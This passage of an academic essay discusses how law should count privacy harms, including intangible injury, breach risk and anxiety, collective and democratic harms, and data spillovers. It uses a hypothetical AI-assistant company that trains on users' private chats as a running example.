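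Objective harm is the unexpected or forced use of information against the person it describes. A doctor who examines a patient to treat them is not using the information against the patient. Someone who knowingly gives a company an email address for marketing, in return for a chance to win a prize, suffers no objective harm when the marketing arrives. A neighbour's low opinion based on gossip does count, even though it can't be measured in money.

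The two kinds of harm are related like assault and battery. In American law, battery is unwanted contact, and assault is the fear of it. Similarly, people often fear being watched because of what someone may do with the information.

Neither kind of harm requires a human observer. Judge Richard Posner argued that processing personal data by computer does no harm until a person sees the data. Calo replies by imagining a police force that scans a psychologist's notes by computer and automatically fines every patient who mentioned smoking marijuana. No officer reads the notes, but the information is still used against the patients.

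Calo also suggests comparing subjective harms by multiplying people's dislike of being observed by the amount of observation they experience. People may mind street cameras only slightly, perhaps two on a scale of ten, but if the cameras are everywhere and keep their footage, the harm could reach eight. The numbers are only illustrative and do not convert into money, but the example shows that his limit still allows for serious harm without financial loss.

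Calo's account excludes the mere risk of misuse, because "a chance of a burn" is not a burn. It also treats society-wide damage to trust or creativity as a separate kind of harm, even when many privacy harms contribute to it. To defend his doubts about the unnoticed Peeping Tom, Calo imagines an inventor who can watch private life on a distant planet through a telescope but cannot affect it. Calo does not find this troubling, and concludes that people object to the Peeping Tom because they imagine the victim finding out. But the inventor has no relationship with the distant beings, while the Peeping Tom lives among the people he watches and may owe them respect even if they never find out.

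Solove rejects the search for a boundary around privacy. He thinks that privacy problems resemble one another but have no single feature in common, and that whether something is a problem matters more than whether it is a privacy problem. Calo answers that resemblance alone gives no basis for arguing that a problem should not count as a privacy problem, or that a new one should.

A more practical difficulty is that, on Calo's account, a company can reduce the harm by keeping quiet. If the maker of the AI assistant tells its 20 million users about the training, those who feel watched suffer subjective harm. If it says nothing, they suffer no harm unless someone uses their chats against them. Calo accepts that letters about data breaches cause distress, but he defends the laws that require them because the letters help people protect themselves. That is a good reason to require companies to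 tell people, but it doesn't give a company a reason to volunteer the information if doing so would increase the compensation it owes.

Calo complains that demands for proof of harm often hinder redress, and he does not argue that courts should turn away everyone who falls outside his two categories. A law can also limit claims by defining the wrong instead of the harm. Trespass is clearly limited by the property boundary, and a privacy statute can list exactly what a company must not do. The need to limit claims therefore supports an injury requirement only if defining the wrong would not limit them enough.

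### Financial loss or proved distress

These arguments give little support to a rule that only financial loss counts. The woman in *De May* was worse off though she lost no money, so the compensation argument applies to her as much as to someone with a stolen bank card. Kavanaugh did not require financial loss in *TransUnion* either, and he left open whether people who knew about a risk could sue over an emotional injury it had caused. American courts still require financial loss for most contract claims and, since *Doe v. Chao* and a later ruling, for damages under the Privacy Act.

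The best reason for that stricter rule is that distress is easy to exaggerate and hard to check. Calo thinks courts can assess it, with experts if necessary, by investigating whether someone felt observed and whether they expected a particular use of their data. Courts that hear claims for emotional distress already make similar judgments.

People who accept distress as harm still disagree about how much of it a claimant should have to show. The Advocate General would have excluded mere annoyance or upset. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not create a right to compensation, but it refused to require the harm to reach any particular level of seriousness, as reported in Agence Europe's *CJEU rules infringement of GDPR does not, by itself, confer right to compensation*. In Britain, the pensions administrator Equiniti pleaded that claims over misaddressed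 letters were too trivial to hear.

The choice between these thresholds would decide which users of the AI assistant could recover compensation:

| User | Tangible harm required | Any proved harm accepted | Only serious harm accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job because the assistant repeated a private chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost sleep for months after learning of the training | No | Yes | Probably |
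| Was briefly upset | No | Yes, if they can prove it | No |
| Never found out | No | No | No |

A user who lost sleep fares better under a rule that requires proof of distress than under one that counts only financial loss. But the company had used every user's chats in the same way. Under the distress rule, its liability would depend on how anxious its users were and how many of them found out, and neither has much to do with how badly the company behaved.

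## The case that intangible injuries to individuals should count

Citron and Solove think that when a company misuses its users' data, all of those users have usually lost something. If courts accepted this, the company's liability would depend less on how anxious its users are. Citron and Solove argue that misuse of data injures people in many ways, and that judges overlook most of these because they expect injuries to be physical or financial. They also argue that many privacy lawsuits serve purposes for which the claimant's injury does not matter. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

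### Seven kinds of privacy harm

Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Courts have the least trouble recognizing physical harm. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man bought Amy Boyer's work address from a data broker, which had obtained it by having someone phone Boyer and lie about the reason for the call. He went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that the broker owed a duty of reasonable care to people whose information it sold.

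Economic harm is also harder to recognise when a company profits from people's data without reducing their bank balances than when a thief spends their money. American Express sorted its cardholders by spending habits and used the profiles for marketing. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), an Illinois court held that this had caused the cardholders no economic loss. The court reasoned that the lists were valuable because the company had sorted and combined the names, and that each name was still worth as much to its owner as before.

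LinkedIn, the professional networking site, copied the email addresses of users' contacts and repeatedly invited those contacts to join. Users complained that their contacts might blame them for the messages, and in 2014 a federal court in California accepted this as a reputational harm.

Psychological harm includes both distress and simple disturbance, such as an unwanted call. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an unwanted text message counts. The Seventh Circuit compared the buzz of an unwanted text to the ringing of a phone and treated both as intrusions on a person's peace and quiet. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed a single text as a momentary annoyance in 2019, but changed its position in 2023.

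Autonomy harm, the broadest category, is interference with people's choices. It covers coercion, manipulation, failure to inform people, thwarted expectations, lack of control over data, and chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful activities such as political speech. In *Long v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2018), an employer rejected job applicants because background checks showed drug convictions. It gave them neither a copy of the report nor a statement of their legal rights, though the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires both. The court held that withholding the report injured the applicants, because they could not respond to it, but that withholding the statement did not, because they had learned of their rights in time to sue. Citron and Solove point out that on this reasoning nobody could ever enforce the duty to tell people their rights, since only people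 who already know their rights would sue, and the court would find them uninjured.

An employer could cause discrimination harm by using data from a period-tracking app to decide whom to promote. A woman who missed a promotion would probably never learn why. The harm would go beyond her lost pay because it would add to an existing inequality, and tort law has no way to count that effect.

Relationship harm is damage to the trust between people. Users of Clue, a period-tracking app, discuss miscarriages and infertility with strangers they have come to rely on. Courts protect some relationships of trust but not others. *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), an earlier article by Solove and Citron, gives the example of a doctor who tells an outsider that a patient is in good health. Courts readily treat this betrayal of trust as a harm, even though the disclosure embarrasses nobody.

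### Why these harms are hard to prove

Many of these harms are slight for each person. One unwanted email wastes a few seconds. Hundreds from different companies are a serious nuisance, but each sender has done little to any one person, and a person who sues one sender cannot recover for what the others did. The Federal Trade Commission has more freedom because, under its policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial.

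Other harms arrive late. Thieves use stolen card numbers quickly, before the bank cancels them, but they can keep a Social Security number for years before using it. By then the time limit for suing may have passed, and the victim may be unable to show which company's breach exposed the number.

People who respond sensibly to a privacy violation can be left without evidence of harm. In *Sarver v. Experian* (2004), a credit report wrongly recorded that a man had gone bankrupt, and he could not prove damage because he had not applied for credit. Under the court's approach, he would have had a stronger claim if he had applied for a loan and been turned down, even though anyone who knew about such an error would be wise to wait to apply until the agency corrected it.

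Claimants have learned to look for a tangible loss, however small. When iPhone users sued Apple because apps had collected their data without consent, they alleged that the transmissions had drained their batteries and used up storage space. The court accepted this as harm. Citron and Solove object that battery drain was not the users' real concern. This approach lets people sue over a trivial tangible loss but may bar those with a serious intangible injury.

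### Risk and anxiety after a data breach

American courts have often dismissed claims by people whose data a hacker has taken but not yet used. In one case over stolen backup tapes, the claimants argued that the theft had made them nearly ten times more likely to suffer identity theft. The court replied that the size of the increase was irrelevant, because fraud was still not "certainly impending".

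*Risk and Anxiety* argues that the increase in risk is itself a loss. Suppose two identical safes are for sale, but strangers may have learned the combination to one, and the owner cannot change it. Buyers would pay less for that safe even if no stranger had ever opened it. Similarly, a person whose Social Security number has been stolen is in a weaker position than before.

Solove and Citron also answer Calo's remark that a chance of a burn is not a burn, arguing that a breach harms people even if no fraud follows. People spend money on credit monitoring and time checking their accounts. They may put off buying a house, because a thief could ruin their credit record after they have paid a deposit.

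Courts already compensate for risk in some medical cases. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a doctor damaged a woman's intestines and left her with an 8% to 16% chance of a future bowel obstruction. The court allowed her to recover damages in proportion to that chance. In other malpractice cases, patients have recovered the cost of medical monitoring, meaning regular tests to catch a disease early. Courts have also compensated people for fear. A police officer bitten by an AIDS patient could sue over his fear of catching the disease, and a worker exposed to asbestos could sue over a reasonable fear of cancer.

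The comparison is limited because in these cases something had already happened to the claimant's body. Most courts that allow claims for fear of AIDS require proof of actual exposure to HIV. A judge could accept these rulings and still reject a claim by someone whose file a hacker may never have opened. The privacy torts are better precedents for anxiety claims because they compensate distress without requiring bodily contact. But they mostly deal with people who deliberately pried into or published private information, whereas a company that suffers a breach has usually just been careless.

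### How often breaches lead to fraud

Whether a breach puts people in a weaker position is partly a question of fact. The best American figures come from a supplement to the National Crime Victimization Survey, which Harrell (2024) used in *Data Breach Notifications and Identity Theft, 2021*. The supplement covers identity theft and breach notices among people aged 16 or older. About 23.9 million people, or 9% of that population, had been victims of identity theft in the previous year, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *In 2021, 1 in 10 persons had been victims of identity theft* (2023). The National Criminal Justice Association's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data* reports that 24% of victims had received a breach notice, compared with 11% of non-victims.

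Together, these figures imply that about 18% of people who received a notice were victims of identity theft in the same year, compared with about 8% of those who did not. Receiving a notice is therefore associated with roughly double the risk, though most recipients reported no fraud that year.

The survey does not show that the breaches caused the difference. People with many online accounts will receive more breach notices and give thieves more opportunities. Victims may remember a notice better than other people, and some frauds will have happened before the breach. On the other hand, a one-year window misses thieves who wait longer. The Bureau examined possible errors in the survey, including how it defines identity theft, in *Assessing the Measurement of Identity Theft through the Identity Theft Supplement* (2023).

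The losses also vary widely. The National Criminal Justice Association's *Nearly One Tenth of U.S. Population Were Identity Theft Victims in Year* reports an average direct loss of $880, with averages of $620 for misuse of a credit card and $3,430 when a thief opened a new account. About 56% of victims spent a day or less sorting out the problems, while 10% were severely distressed.

A court could use such figures to price risk, as the judges did in *Petriello*. If breaches caused the entire ten-percentage-point difference, the extra risk would be worth about $88 per person for that year, and a breach affecting a million people would cost the company $88 million. The $88 figure is probably too high for stolen card numbers, since card companies often refund fraudulent charges, and too low for Social Security numbers, which stay useful to thieves for much longer.

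Evidence on what people spend is older and less relevant to the question. *Risk and Anxiety* cites figures from 2012, when repairing identity theft cost an average of $1,769 but the median loss was $300. These figures measure losses to fraud victims rather than what everyone affected by a breach spends on protection. Companies often offer free credit monitoring after a breach, so many people may spend more time than money on precautions.

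Courts may treat lost time as an injury but still limit what a class can seek. In *Adkins v. Facebook*, the court held that a man had standing because of the risk of identity theft and the time he had lost, but it refused to certify a class seeking money for future credit monitoring, as the consultancy Edgeworth Economics explains in *Legal and Economic Analysis of "Risk of Future Economic Harm" Theories*.

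Figures on emotional harm depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Consumer Impact Report*, 14.4% of victims who had contacted the centre, a nonprofit that helps them, said they had seriously considered self-harm, compared with 67.8% of self-described victims in a general consumer sample. The gap is so large that neither figure can be assumed to represent the typical victim. Both figures also come from people who had suffered fraud or a scam, so they are weak evidence about people who have only received a breach letter.

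### Matching the remedy to the purpose

Citron and Solove think that whether a claimant should have to prove harm depends on the purpose of the lawsuit. If the purpose is compensation, the claimant should prove harm because the court has to know what was lost. If it is deterrence, the court needs a sum large enough to discourage this company and others from breaking the law, and one claimant's loss is a poor guide to that sum. If the purpose is to put something right, for instance by ordering a company to delete data, the court only has to decide whether there is a problem an order could fix.

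They then apply this to the main kinds of claim. Someone who sues in tort for compensation should have to show harm, but someone who only wants a court order to stop the conduct should not. In contract cases, courts should enforce the promise or undo the deal, and award lawyers' fees and modest damages for the trouble of suing. When a statute lets people sue and does not mention harm, judges should not add that requirement, because the legislature has chosen to have private claimants enforce the law.

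Judges have often done the opposite. An Illinois village printed drivers' personal details, such as height and weight, on parking tickets left on windscreens. This broke a federal law on drivers' records, but in *Senne v. Village of Palatine* (2015) an appeals court rejected the claim for lack of evidence of harm, though the law required none. In *Stoops v. Wells Fargo* (2016), a woman had bought thirty-five mobile phones to catch unlawful telemarketing calls. The court dismissed her case, reasoning that calls she wanted to receive had not invaded her privacy. Citron and Solove argue that she was doing what Congress had hoped someone would do.

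Their best example may be the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In that law, Congress restricted people's right to sue credit agencies under state law for defamation or invasion of privacy, and gave them a federal claim in exchange. If a federal court dismisses that claim for lack of harm, people can lose both the state and federal claims.

This approach would not always favour claimants. Paying a few cents each to a billion people could ruin a company without noticeably helping anyone, so Citron and Solove would let courts award a smaller sum that would still deter violations. They would also let legislatures tell courts to require proof of harm when a regulator has already punished the company enough.

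A user of the AI assistant who lost a job or months of sleep could seek compensation by proving the loss. A suit on behalf of all 20 million users could ask for a penalty, or for an order to delete the chats, without proving what happened to each one.

But Citron and Solove do not say how to calculate the penalty. A common approach in economics is to make a wrongdoer pay for all the harm it causes, increased to account for the chance that it escapes detection. A court using this approach would still have to estimate the total harm to users, even if no individual had to prove a share of it. The court could instead take away the company's profit from the misuse. That is simpler, but a company that sometimes escapes detection would still profit overall.

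### Wronged without being harmed

According to one moral argument, using someone's data without the right to do so wrongs that person even if they suffer no consequences. They would then have a complaint of their own, separate from any penalty that might deter the company. Suppose a man reads a colleague's diary, puts it back and never tells anyone. Her life goes on as before, but most people would think he owes her an apology.

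Seynhaeve (2022), in *The ethics of data privacy*, defends a version of this argument by basing privacy on respect for persons, the principle that every person has inherent value. In this account, people share information in particular settings and circumstances, and someone who violates their privacy fails to respect them, whatever the consequences. Other values can still outweigh privacy, and valid consent can make a use of data acceptable. People who instead justify privacy by the harm it prevents have to define and predict harm, and Seynhaeve thinks they can do neither reliably while technology changes so fast. Their opponents have the same problem. Privacy can prevent distress but also cause it, and support democracy but also hide wrongdoing, so each side can always point to possible harms.

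This explains the case of the unnoticed Peeping Tom better than a search for harm to his victim does, and it applies equally to users who never hear about the AI assistant's training.

The argument gives weaker support to large awards. If there is no loss to compensate, a payment of hundreds of dollars would need a further justification, such as deterrence. The argument also fits some breaches better than others. A company that secretly uses private chats for profit has treated its users as a resource, but a clerk who sends a letter to an old address has hardly shown anyone disrespect, even though the mistake may break the same law.

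### What would still fail to count

*Risk and Anxiety* proposes a test of reasonableness because distress is easy to exaggerate. For risk, a court would award the cost of the precautions a reasonable person would take, even if the claimant had not taken them. Claimants could not raise their damages by buying expensive services. For anxiety, the court would ask whether the distress was reasonable in the circumstances. European and British courts similarly ask whether a fear is well founded.

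Solove and Citron would find harm if a hacker has tried to open accounts in the claimant's name, or in the names of other people in the same breach, but the test would exclude some claims. They would generally find no harm if a thief takes a laptop with securely encrypted data. They would also reject a claim over paper medical records that someone threw into a dumpster, if the company recovered them all, because it is so unlikely that anyone read them.

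So a claimant could not win compensation just by pleading anxiety. But the test shows only that a typical person would worry, not that the claimant did. In employment-discrimination cases, courts sometimes award damages for distress on the claimant's word alone. If they did the same after a serious breach, anyone who claimed distress could recover damages. Awards for risk avoid this problem, because the cost of reasonable precautions does not depend on what the claimant felt.

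Judges would probably still disagree about borderline cases, since "reasonable" is imprecise. Calo, who largely agrees with Solove and Citron, suggests in *A Long-Standing Debate* that clear legislation might do more. Since 2006, federal law has required American shops to shorten the card numbers on printed receipts, with damages of up to $1,000 per violation. For years, many courts allowed claims without asking whether anyone had lost money, and Calo notes that receipts with too many digits have almost disappeared. Other courts dismissed such claims, including one in 2018 that stressed that only the customer and his lawyers had seen the receipt. Calo thinks the theory is incomplete because it does not address whether Congress can create a right to be free from risk or anxiety.

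The typology of seven harms excludes much less than the test for data breaches. Almost any misuse of data takes away some of a person's control over it, and Citron and Solove count lack of control as a harm. This harm would seem to cover the medical records in the dumpster, which their earlier article left out. If so, a claimant could nearly always prove harm by proving the breach, and keeping the requirement to prove harm for compensation would make little difference.

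James Cooper and Joshua Wright, two critics of the Federal Trade Commission's approach to privacy, make a similar objection using the example of a smart-oven app that records how people use the oven and improperly shares the information with other companies. They accept that this would surprise the owners but deny that surprise is a harm. Citron and Solove reply that a market cannot work fairly if customers are wrong about what they are buying. Their reply is a good reason to stop the oven company, but it concerns damage to shoppers in general and does not show that an owner who never cared about the data has lost anything.

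## Privacy as a social value and the collective-harm argument

Some scholars think that much of the damage from misused data, like the harm to shoppers in the smart-oven example, falls on a group or a whole society, and that adding up each person's losses will miss most of it.

Those who see privacy as a social value give two main reasons. Privacy may support things that everyone relies on, such as open political debate. Data about one person also often reveal facts about others, so a decision to share data rarely affects only the person who makes it. Either reason could justify regulation, but paying an individual because society was harmed requires further argument.

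### What privacy does for a society

In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the political scientist Priscilla Regan argued that privacy is a common value, because nearly everyone wants some and people broadly agree about what it is. She also argued that it is a public value, because democracy depends on it, and a collective value, because technology and markets make it hard for anyone to have privacy unless everyone has a similar minimum.

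Calling privacy a common value, meaning one that nearly everyone holds, does little to challenge the view that it is an individual choice. Nearly everyone wants a comfortable bed, but that does not make beds a matter for collective decision. Calling privacy a collective value is a bigger challenge, since it implies that people cannot secure privacy just by choosing well for themselves.

Regan (1999), in *Privacy as a Common Good in the Digital World*, uses a shopping mall to illustrate privacy as a common good. A shopper who wants more privacy can pay in cash, one who wants less can wear a name tag, and neither choice affects anyone else. But if some shoppers use their anonymity to misbehave and the managers install cameras, everyone loses privacy. On the internet, default settings already record what people do, and avoiding this takes time and effort. Regan compares the network to a common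 pasture, whose condition depends on how everyone uses it.

The comparison is less exact for the data themselves. Once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can catch it, but any number of companies can use the same fact about a person. Regan suggests that overuse does its damage by making people distrustful. Some lie about their age or income on website forms, which makes the data less useful to the companies that collect them. Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, compares users' trust to the fishery. Trust can recover from some exploitation, but if companies together exploit it too heavily, it can collapse and hurt the companies too.

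Regan concluded from American legislative debates that the individualistic idea of privacy popular in the 1960s and 1970s was a poor basis for policy. One reason is that one person's wish to be left alone can easily look small beside public safety when officials weigh the two. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, usually balances the individual's interest in privacy against society's interest in the measure that restricts it, as van der Sloot explains in *The Individual in the Big Data Era*. If privacy also benefits society, there is a public interest on both sides.

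The legal scholar Paul Schwartz argued in 1999 that democratic deliberation depends on privacy in databases. People who expect someone to record what they read and say may avoid unpopular ideas, which weakens public debate. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar objects in *Data Pollution* (2018) that such harms still derive from injuries to the individuals whose data companies take. He is right about where the harm starts, but it can spread well beyond those individuals, because even a voter who doesn't mind being recorded hears fewer arguments when other people go quiet.

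The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum also looks beyond the individual. In her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. A doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a colleague helping with the treatment, but not with the patient's employer. These norms belong to a community, so whether someone has broken them doesn't depend on how upset a particular patient is.

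The law professor William Simon, writing in Boston Review, complains that this theory gives too much weight to custom. Under it, he argues, a toll collector may notice contraband on the back seat of a car, because people are used to that, but the police may not check electronic toll records to see whether the car was near a crime. Simon points out that most privacy advocates would reject an appeal to custom in an argument about the death penalty or gay marriage. Nissenbaum does allow a new practice to replace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better, but people would still disagree about those purposes, especially for something as new as an AI assistant. The theory is also better at identifying wrongs than at measuring losses. A court could use it to find that the assistant's maker broke the norms of private conversation, but not to decide what any user should receive.

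### Whether surveillance silences people

The claim that democracy needs privacy is partly a claim about behaviour, which researchers could test after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after that date. Independent raters scored each term for sensitivity. After the revelations, people searched less for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found a similar fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism.

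Comparisons of this kind cannot rule out every other cause, since interest in a subject also rises and falls with the news. The bigger difficulty is applying them to companies, which usually cannot arrest people for what they read, as a government can. The effect also depends on people knowing about the surveillance. If a company secretly trains an AI assistant on private chats, nobody censors themselves because of it until the practice becomes known. After that, people may say less to every assistant, including those whose makers obeyed the law. Public debate and honest companies would both be worse off, but it would be hard to find one person with a clear claim for that loss.

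Regan relied on weaker evidence, a 1997 survey in which more than half of non-users said they would be more likely to use the internet if it protected their privacy. Internet use then grew enormously without that protection.

Simon thinks the fear of surveillance is exaggerated. He argues that critics have trouble finding examples of serious harm from government abuse and rely instead on the chilling effect, while private individuals have used recordings to humiliate and blackmail people. The police need some ability to trace the culprits, and if surveillance helps them, it may have a "warming effect" by letting people speak without fear of private attack. He cites the writer Jane Jacobs, who thought "eyes on the street" made city life safer and more adventurous. Surveillance can also restrain powerful people, which is why prisoners' advocates often ask for more cameras.

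Simon does not measure the warming effect, so it would be hard to weigh against the fall in searches. He also says that algorithmic surveillance has none of the racial bias of police officers. Ben-Shahar cites research that makes this doubtful, including a study in which online ads suggesting an arrest record appeared more often beside searches for Black-sounding names. But Simon mostly defends accountable surveillance by the state. He agrees that private misuse of data does serious harm, so companies can draw little support from his argument.

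### How one person's data reveal another's

One person's loss of privacy can spread to others even if nobody changes their behaviour. Someone who sends a DNA sample to an ancestry website reveals facts about siblings and cousins who never agreed to it. When Google scanned the messages in its users' Gmail accounts, it also scanned those from people who had chosen not to use Gmail. Economists call this an information externality, or data spillover.

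Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, compare protecting privacy to providing other public goods. A person who takes care with data goes to all the trouble, while other people get part of the benefit. Everyone therefore takes too little care, even if they all value privacy equally. Fairfield and Engel are still fairly hopeful, because people in experiments contribute to public goods much more than standard theory predicts, and more still when they can talk to each other or punish those who do not contribute. They conclude that communities could protect privacy without heavy-handed government.

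Regan replied in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good* (2016) that *Privacy as a Public Good* should have defined a group more clearly and examined more closely the platforms on which groups meet. The 20 million users of an AI assistant are a group only because they use the same product. They do not know one another, and they have no way to punish a user who shares a friend's secrets. Yet knowing the people affected did not stop many MIT students from giving up their friends' email addresses in exchange for a pizza.

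*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how spillovers lower the price of data. Suppose a company wants to predict a trait of two people, such as how reliably they repay loans. Its uncertainty about each person's trait, measured by variance, is 1. The correlation between the two traits is 0.8, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect match. If the company learns one person's trait exactly, it removes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its uncertainty about the other person's, leaving 0.36.

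Now suppose that each person values complete privacy about the trait at $1. Someone who expects the other person to sell will lose 64 cents' worth of privacy in any case. By selling, they give up only the remaining 36 cents' worth, so 36 cents is the lowest price they will accept. The other person reasons the same way, so the company can buy both people's data for 72 cents, although together they lose privacy worth $2. In general, if each values privacy at *v* and the correlation is *ρ*, the price for each person is *v*(1 − *ρ*²).

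Whether this sale is wasteful depends on how much the information is worth to the company. If full information about each person is worth more than $1 to the company, the sale creates value overall, and the low price only moves money from the two people to the company. If it is worth 75 cents per person, the company gains $1.50 and still makes a profit, but the sale destroys 50 cents of value. If the two people's traits were unrelated, neither would sell for less than $1, and the company would not buy.

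The two people would do better if they could agree to refuse, since 36 cents is not enough for someone who expects the other to keep quiet. But the company could respond by offering one of them the full $1.

| What happens | Privacy lost | Company pays | Information's worth to company | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both sell | $2.00 | $0.72 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
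| One sells for $1, the other refuses | $1.64 | $1.00 | $1.23 | $0.41 |

The person who refuses in the last row loses 64 cents' worth of privacy and receives nothing.

The full model assumes the data are imperfect, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. With the same correlation of 0.8, the company would buy both people's data even if they valued their privacy at twice what the information was worth to the company. The worst results come when people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten people. If members of one group value privacy at five times what the company gains, a correlation of less than 0.1 between the groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good. Competition between companies does not solve the problem and can make it worse. The market works well if the people who care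 most about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's.

This is another reason not to treat a low price for data as proof that people care little about privacy. Some may sell cheaply because they think companies can already work out most of the information. But the model does not show how often this happens, since it contains no estimates of real correlations or of how much real people value privacy.

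Other models give less pessimistic results. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), the effect depends on how people's data are related. If all shoppers have the same taste, a company with accurate data on enough of them has little need for another shopper's data, and that shopper is worse off when the others share theirs. If tastes are independent and only the errors in their data are related, other people's data alone reveal nothing about that shopper. Shoppers can also learn from one another's data, for instance about which products suit them. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) cites later models in which a ban on sharing can hurt users, for example when companies offer products that complement each other.

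The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, in *Democratic Data*, sees spillovers as the purpose of collecting data. Companies gather data to place people in relation to a wider population. For instance, a lender judges an applicant by how people with similar records repaid their loans, so each borrower's record affects strangers who apply later. Viljoen argues that proposals to give people more control over their data, or more money for it, overlook this. In the worked example, a law that raised the price to 70 cents each would make the two sellers better off, but the company would still buy the data and know just as much about them.

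### Spillovers that help other people

One person's data can also reveal something useful about another. A woman's genetic test may warn her sister about a disease in time to treat it. The sister gains from the same kind of spillover that cost the person in the worked example 64 cents.

Simon uses medicine to argue that people sometimes have a duty to share their data. Treatment records used to be too vague for serious research, but computers have made them much more useful. A group of bioethicists led by Ruth Faden of Johns Hopkins University has proposed that patients should let researchers use their anonymized records. Since almost everyone can expect to benefit from medical research, the group regards refusal as unfair free riding. Simon makes a similar point about people who block the tracking of their internet searches but benefit when other people's searches are used to look for new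 viruses.

Simon compares this to the arrival of aeroplanes. The law could have let every landowner charge airlines for flying overhead, but that would have made air travel nearly impossible. Most people gained more from flights than they lost from the planes above their houses, so nobody needed individual compensation. He thinks the same is true of many uses of data, provided the risks are reasonable and the losses do not fall heavily on particular people.

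His argument has conditions that many companies would not meet. He expects researchers to make their results freely available, since patients would be reluctant to give away information that made someone else rich. He also wants access to the records to be controlled, because anonymization is unlikely to work once data are openly available online. The maker of the AI assistant charges for its product and keeps the profit, so its users have less reason to see their chats as contributions to a common pool, even if training on them improves the product for everyone.

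Ben-Shahar accepts that the benefits of data may be far greater than the harms, and notes that digital medical records have reduced deaths among newborns. But he thinks the law should worry more about the harms, because companies can charge for the benefits they create but don't have to pay for the damage. Companies are less able to charge for the benefits of medical research, since much of the benefit is knowledge that anyone can use.

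These examples are a problem for anyone who defends privacy mainly by its value to society. Solove (2011), in *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right*, quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who argues that privacy "does not trump all other rights or concerns for the common good". If privacy matters because it serves society, a society that would gain more from disclosure has a reason to demand it. Pennsylvania State University charged employees $100 a month if they refused to take part in a health programme whose questionnaire covered marital problems. The university based the charge on its estimate of the extra health costs of those who refused. An employee who thinks the state of a marriage is nobody else's business can object without disputing that estimate, but someone who relies only on social value has to check it.

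### Data as pollution

Ben-Shahar compares misused data to industrial pollution, because both harm people who had no dealings with the company responsible. Facebook gave outside developers access to its users' data, and the firm Cambridge Analytica may have used some of it to spread political falsehoods. If so, the main harm was to the election and to everyone who lives with its result. The users whose data helped target the messages may have been happy with how they voted.

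In another of his examples, the fitness app Strava published a map of where its users exercised. Clusters of activity in remote places revealed the locations of secret American military bases. The danger came from the combined map, since one person's route would have shown very little.

He also thinks this explains the privacy paradox. People say in surveys that they worry about data because they fear its effects on society, and they give their own data away because they don't expect much harm to themselves. This is plausible, since people also worry about air pollution and still drive to work. But it doesn't fit the pizza experiment very well, since the students gave up their friends' privacy as well as their own.

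He uses the comparison to consider the remedies that governments apply to pollution. Governments could limit what companies collect and how long they keep it. Limits are effective, but they also prevent useful ways of using data and can hold back new products. A tax on data would let companies decide which uses were worth the cost. Companies that leak data could also have to pay for the full damage to society and carry insurance against it. Thieves took the financial records of 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax, and banks and insurers would have borne much of the loss from any fraud. A payment based only on customers' own losses would therefore have been too small to make companies careful enough.

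Ben-Shahar distinguishes a data tax from proposals to make companies pay people for their data. Such payments move money between the two parties, but their deal still harms outsiders, and neither party has a reason to stop.

How well a tax works depends on how accurately the harm is estimated. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the ideal tax would be different for every person, which they admit is impractical. A single rate could help in some conditions. They also suggest sending data through an intermediary that removes whatever the data reveal about other people. In the worked example, this would protect the person who refused to sell while still letting the other one sell. It would be much harder with private chats, because removing the information about a friend from a message about that friend's illness would leave little in the message.

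Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They think lawmakers should treat data systems rather like a public utility, with strong oversight bodies and duties of fairness and openness. The GDPR already does some of this. Its rules on accurate records, for example, have little to do with secrecy and would make sense even where people cared little about privacy.

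### From public harm to private lawsuit

Most of these remedies do not involve paying damages to the people whose data a company used. Ben-Shahar thinks lawsuits will fail against data pollution for the reasons they failed against factory smoke. People with lung disease could rarely prove which chimney had caused it, and victims of identity theft face the same problem. Even when victims can prove the cause, a court has little idea how large the total harm is.

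Damages can also go to the wrong people. If Facebook had paid every user whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained, it would have compensated some people who suffered no harm and left out voters who had never used Facebook. Many collective harms also involve no breach of the law. Both people in the worked example sold their data willingly, so a rule that awards damages for unlawful use would not apply to them, but a tax would.

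European human rights law has a similar gap. The European Court of Human Rights generally refuses to hear people who complain about a law that has not affected them, or about harm that has not yet happened. It also turns away people who sue on behalf of society. Van der Sloot argues that this leaves large data systems almost untouched, because they affect whole populations and many people never learn that they are included.

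But a data spillover sometimes harms particular people rather than society in general. The person who refused to sell and lost 64 cents' worth of privacy has suffered a personal loss, and so has a man whose risk of disease becomes public after a cousin's DNA results leak. Ben-Shahar accepts that private claims could work when the harm falls on specific people a court can identify. Spillovers therefore support individual claims better than damage to democracy does, and some of the strongest claims may belong to people who never used the product.

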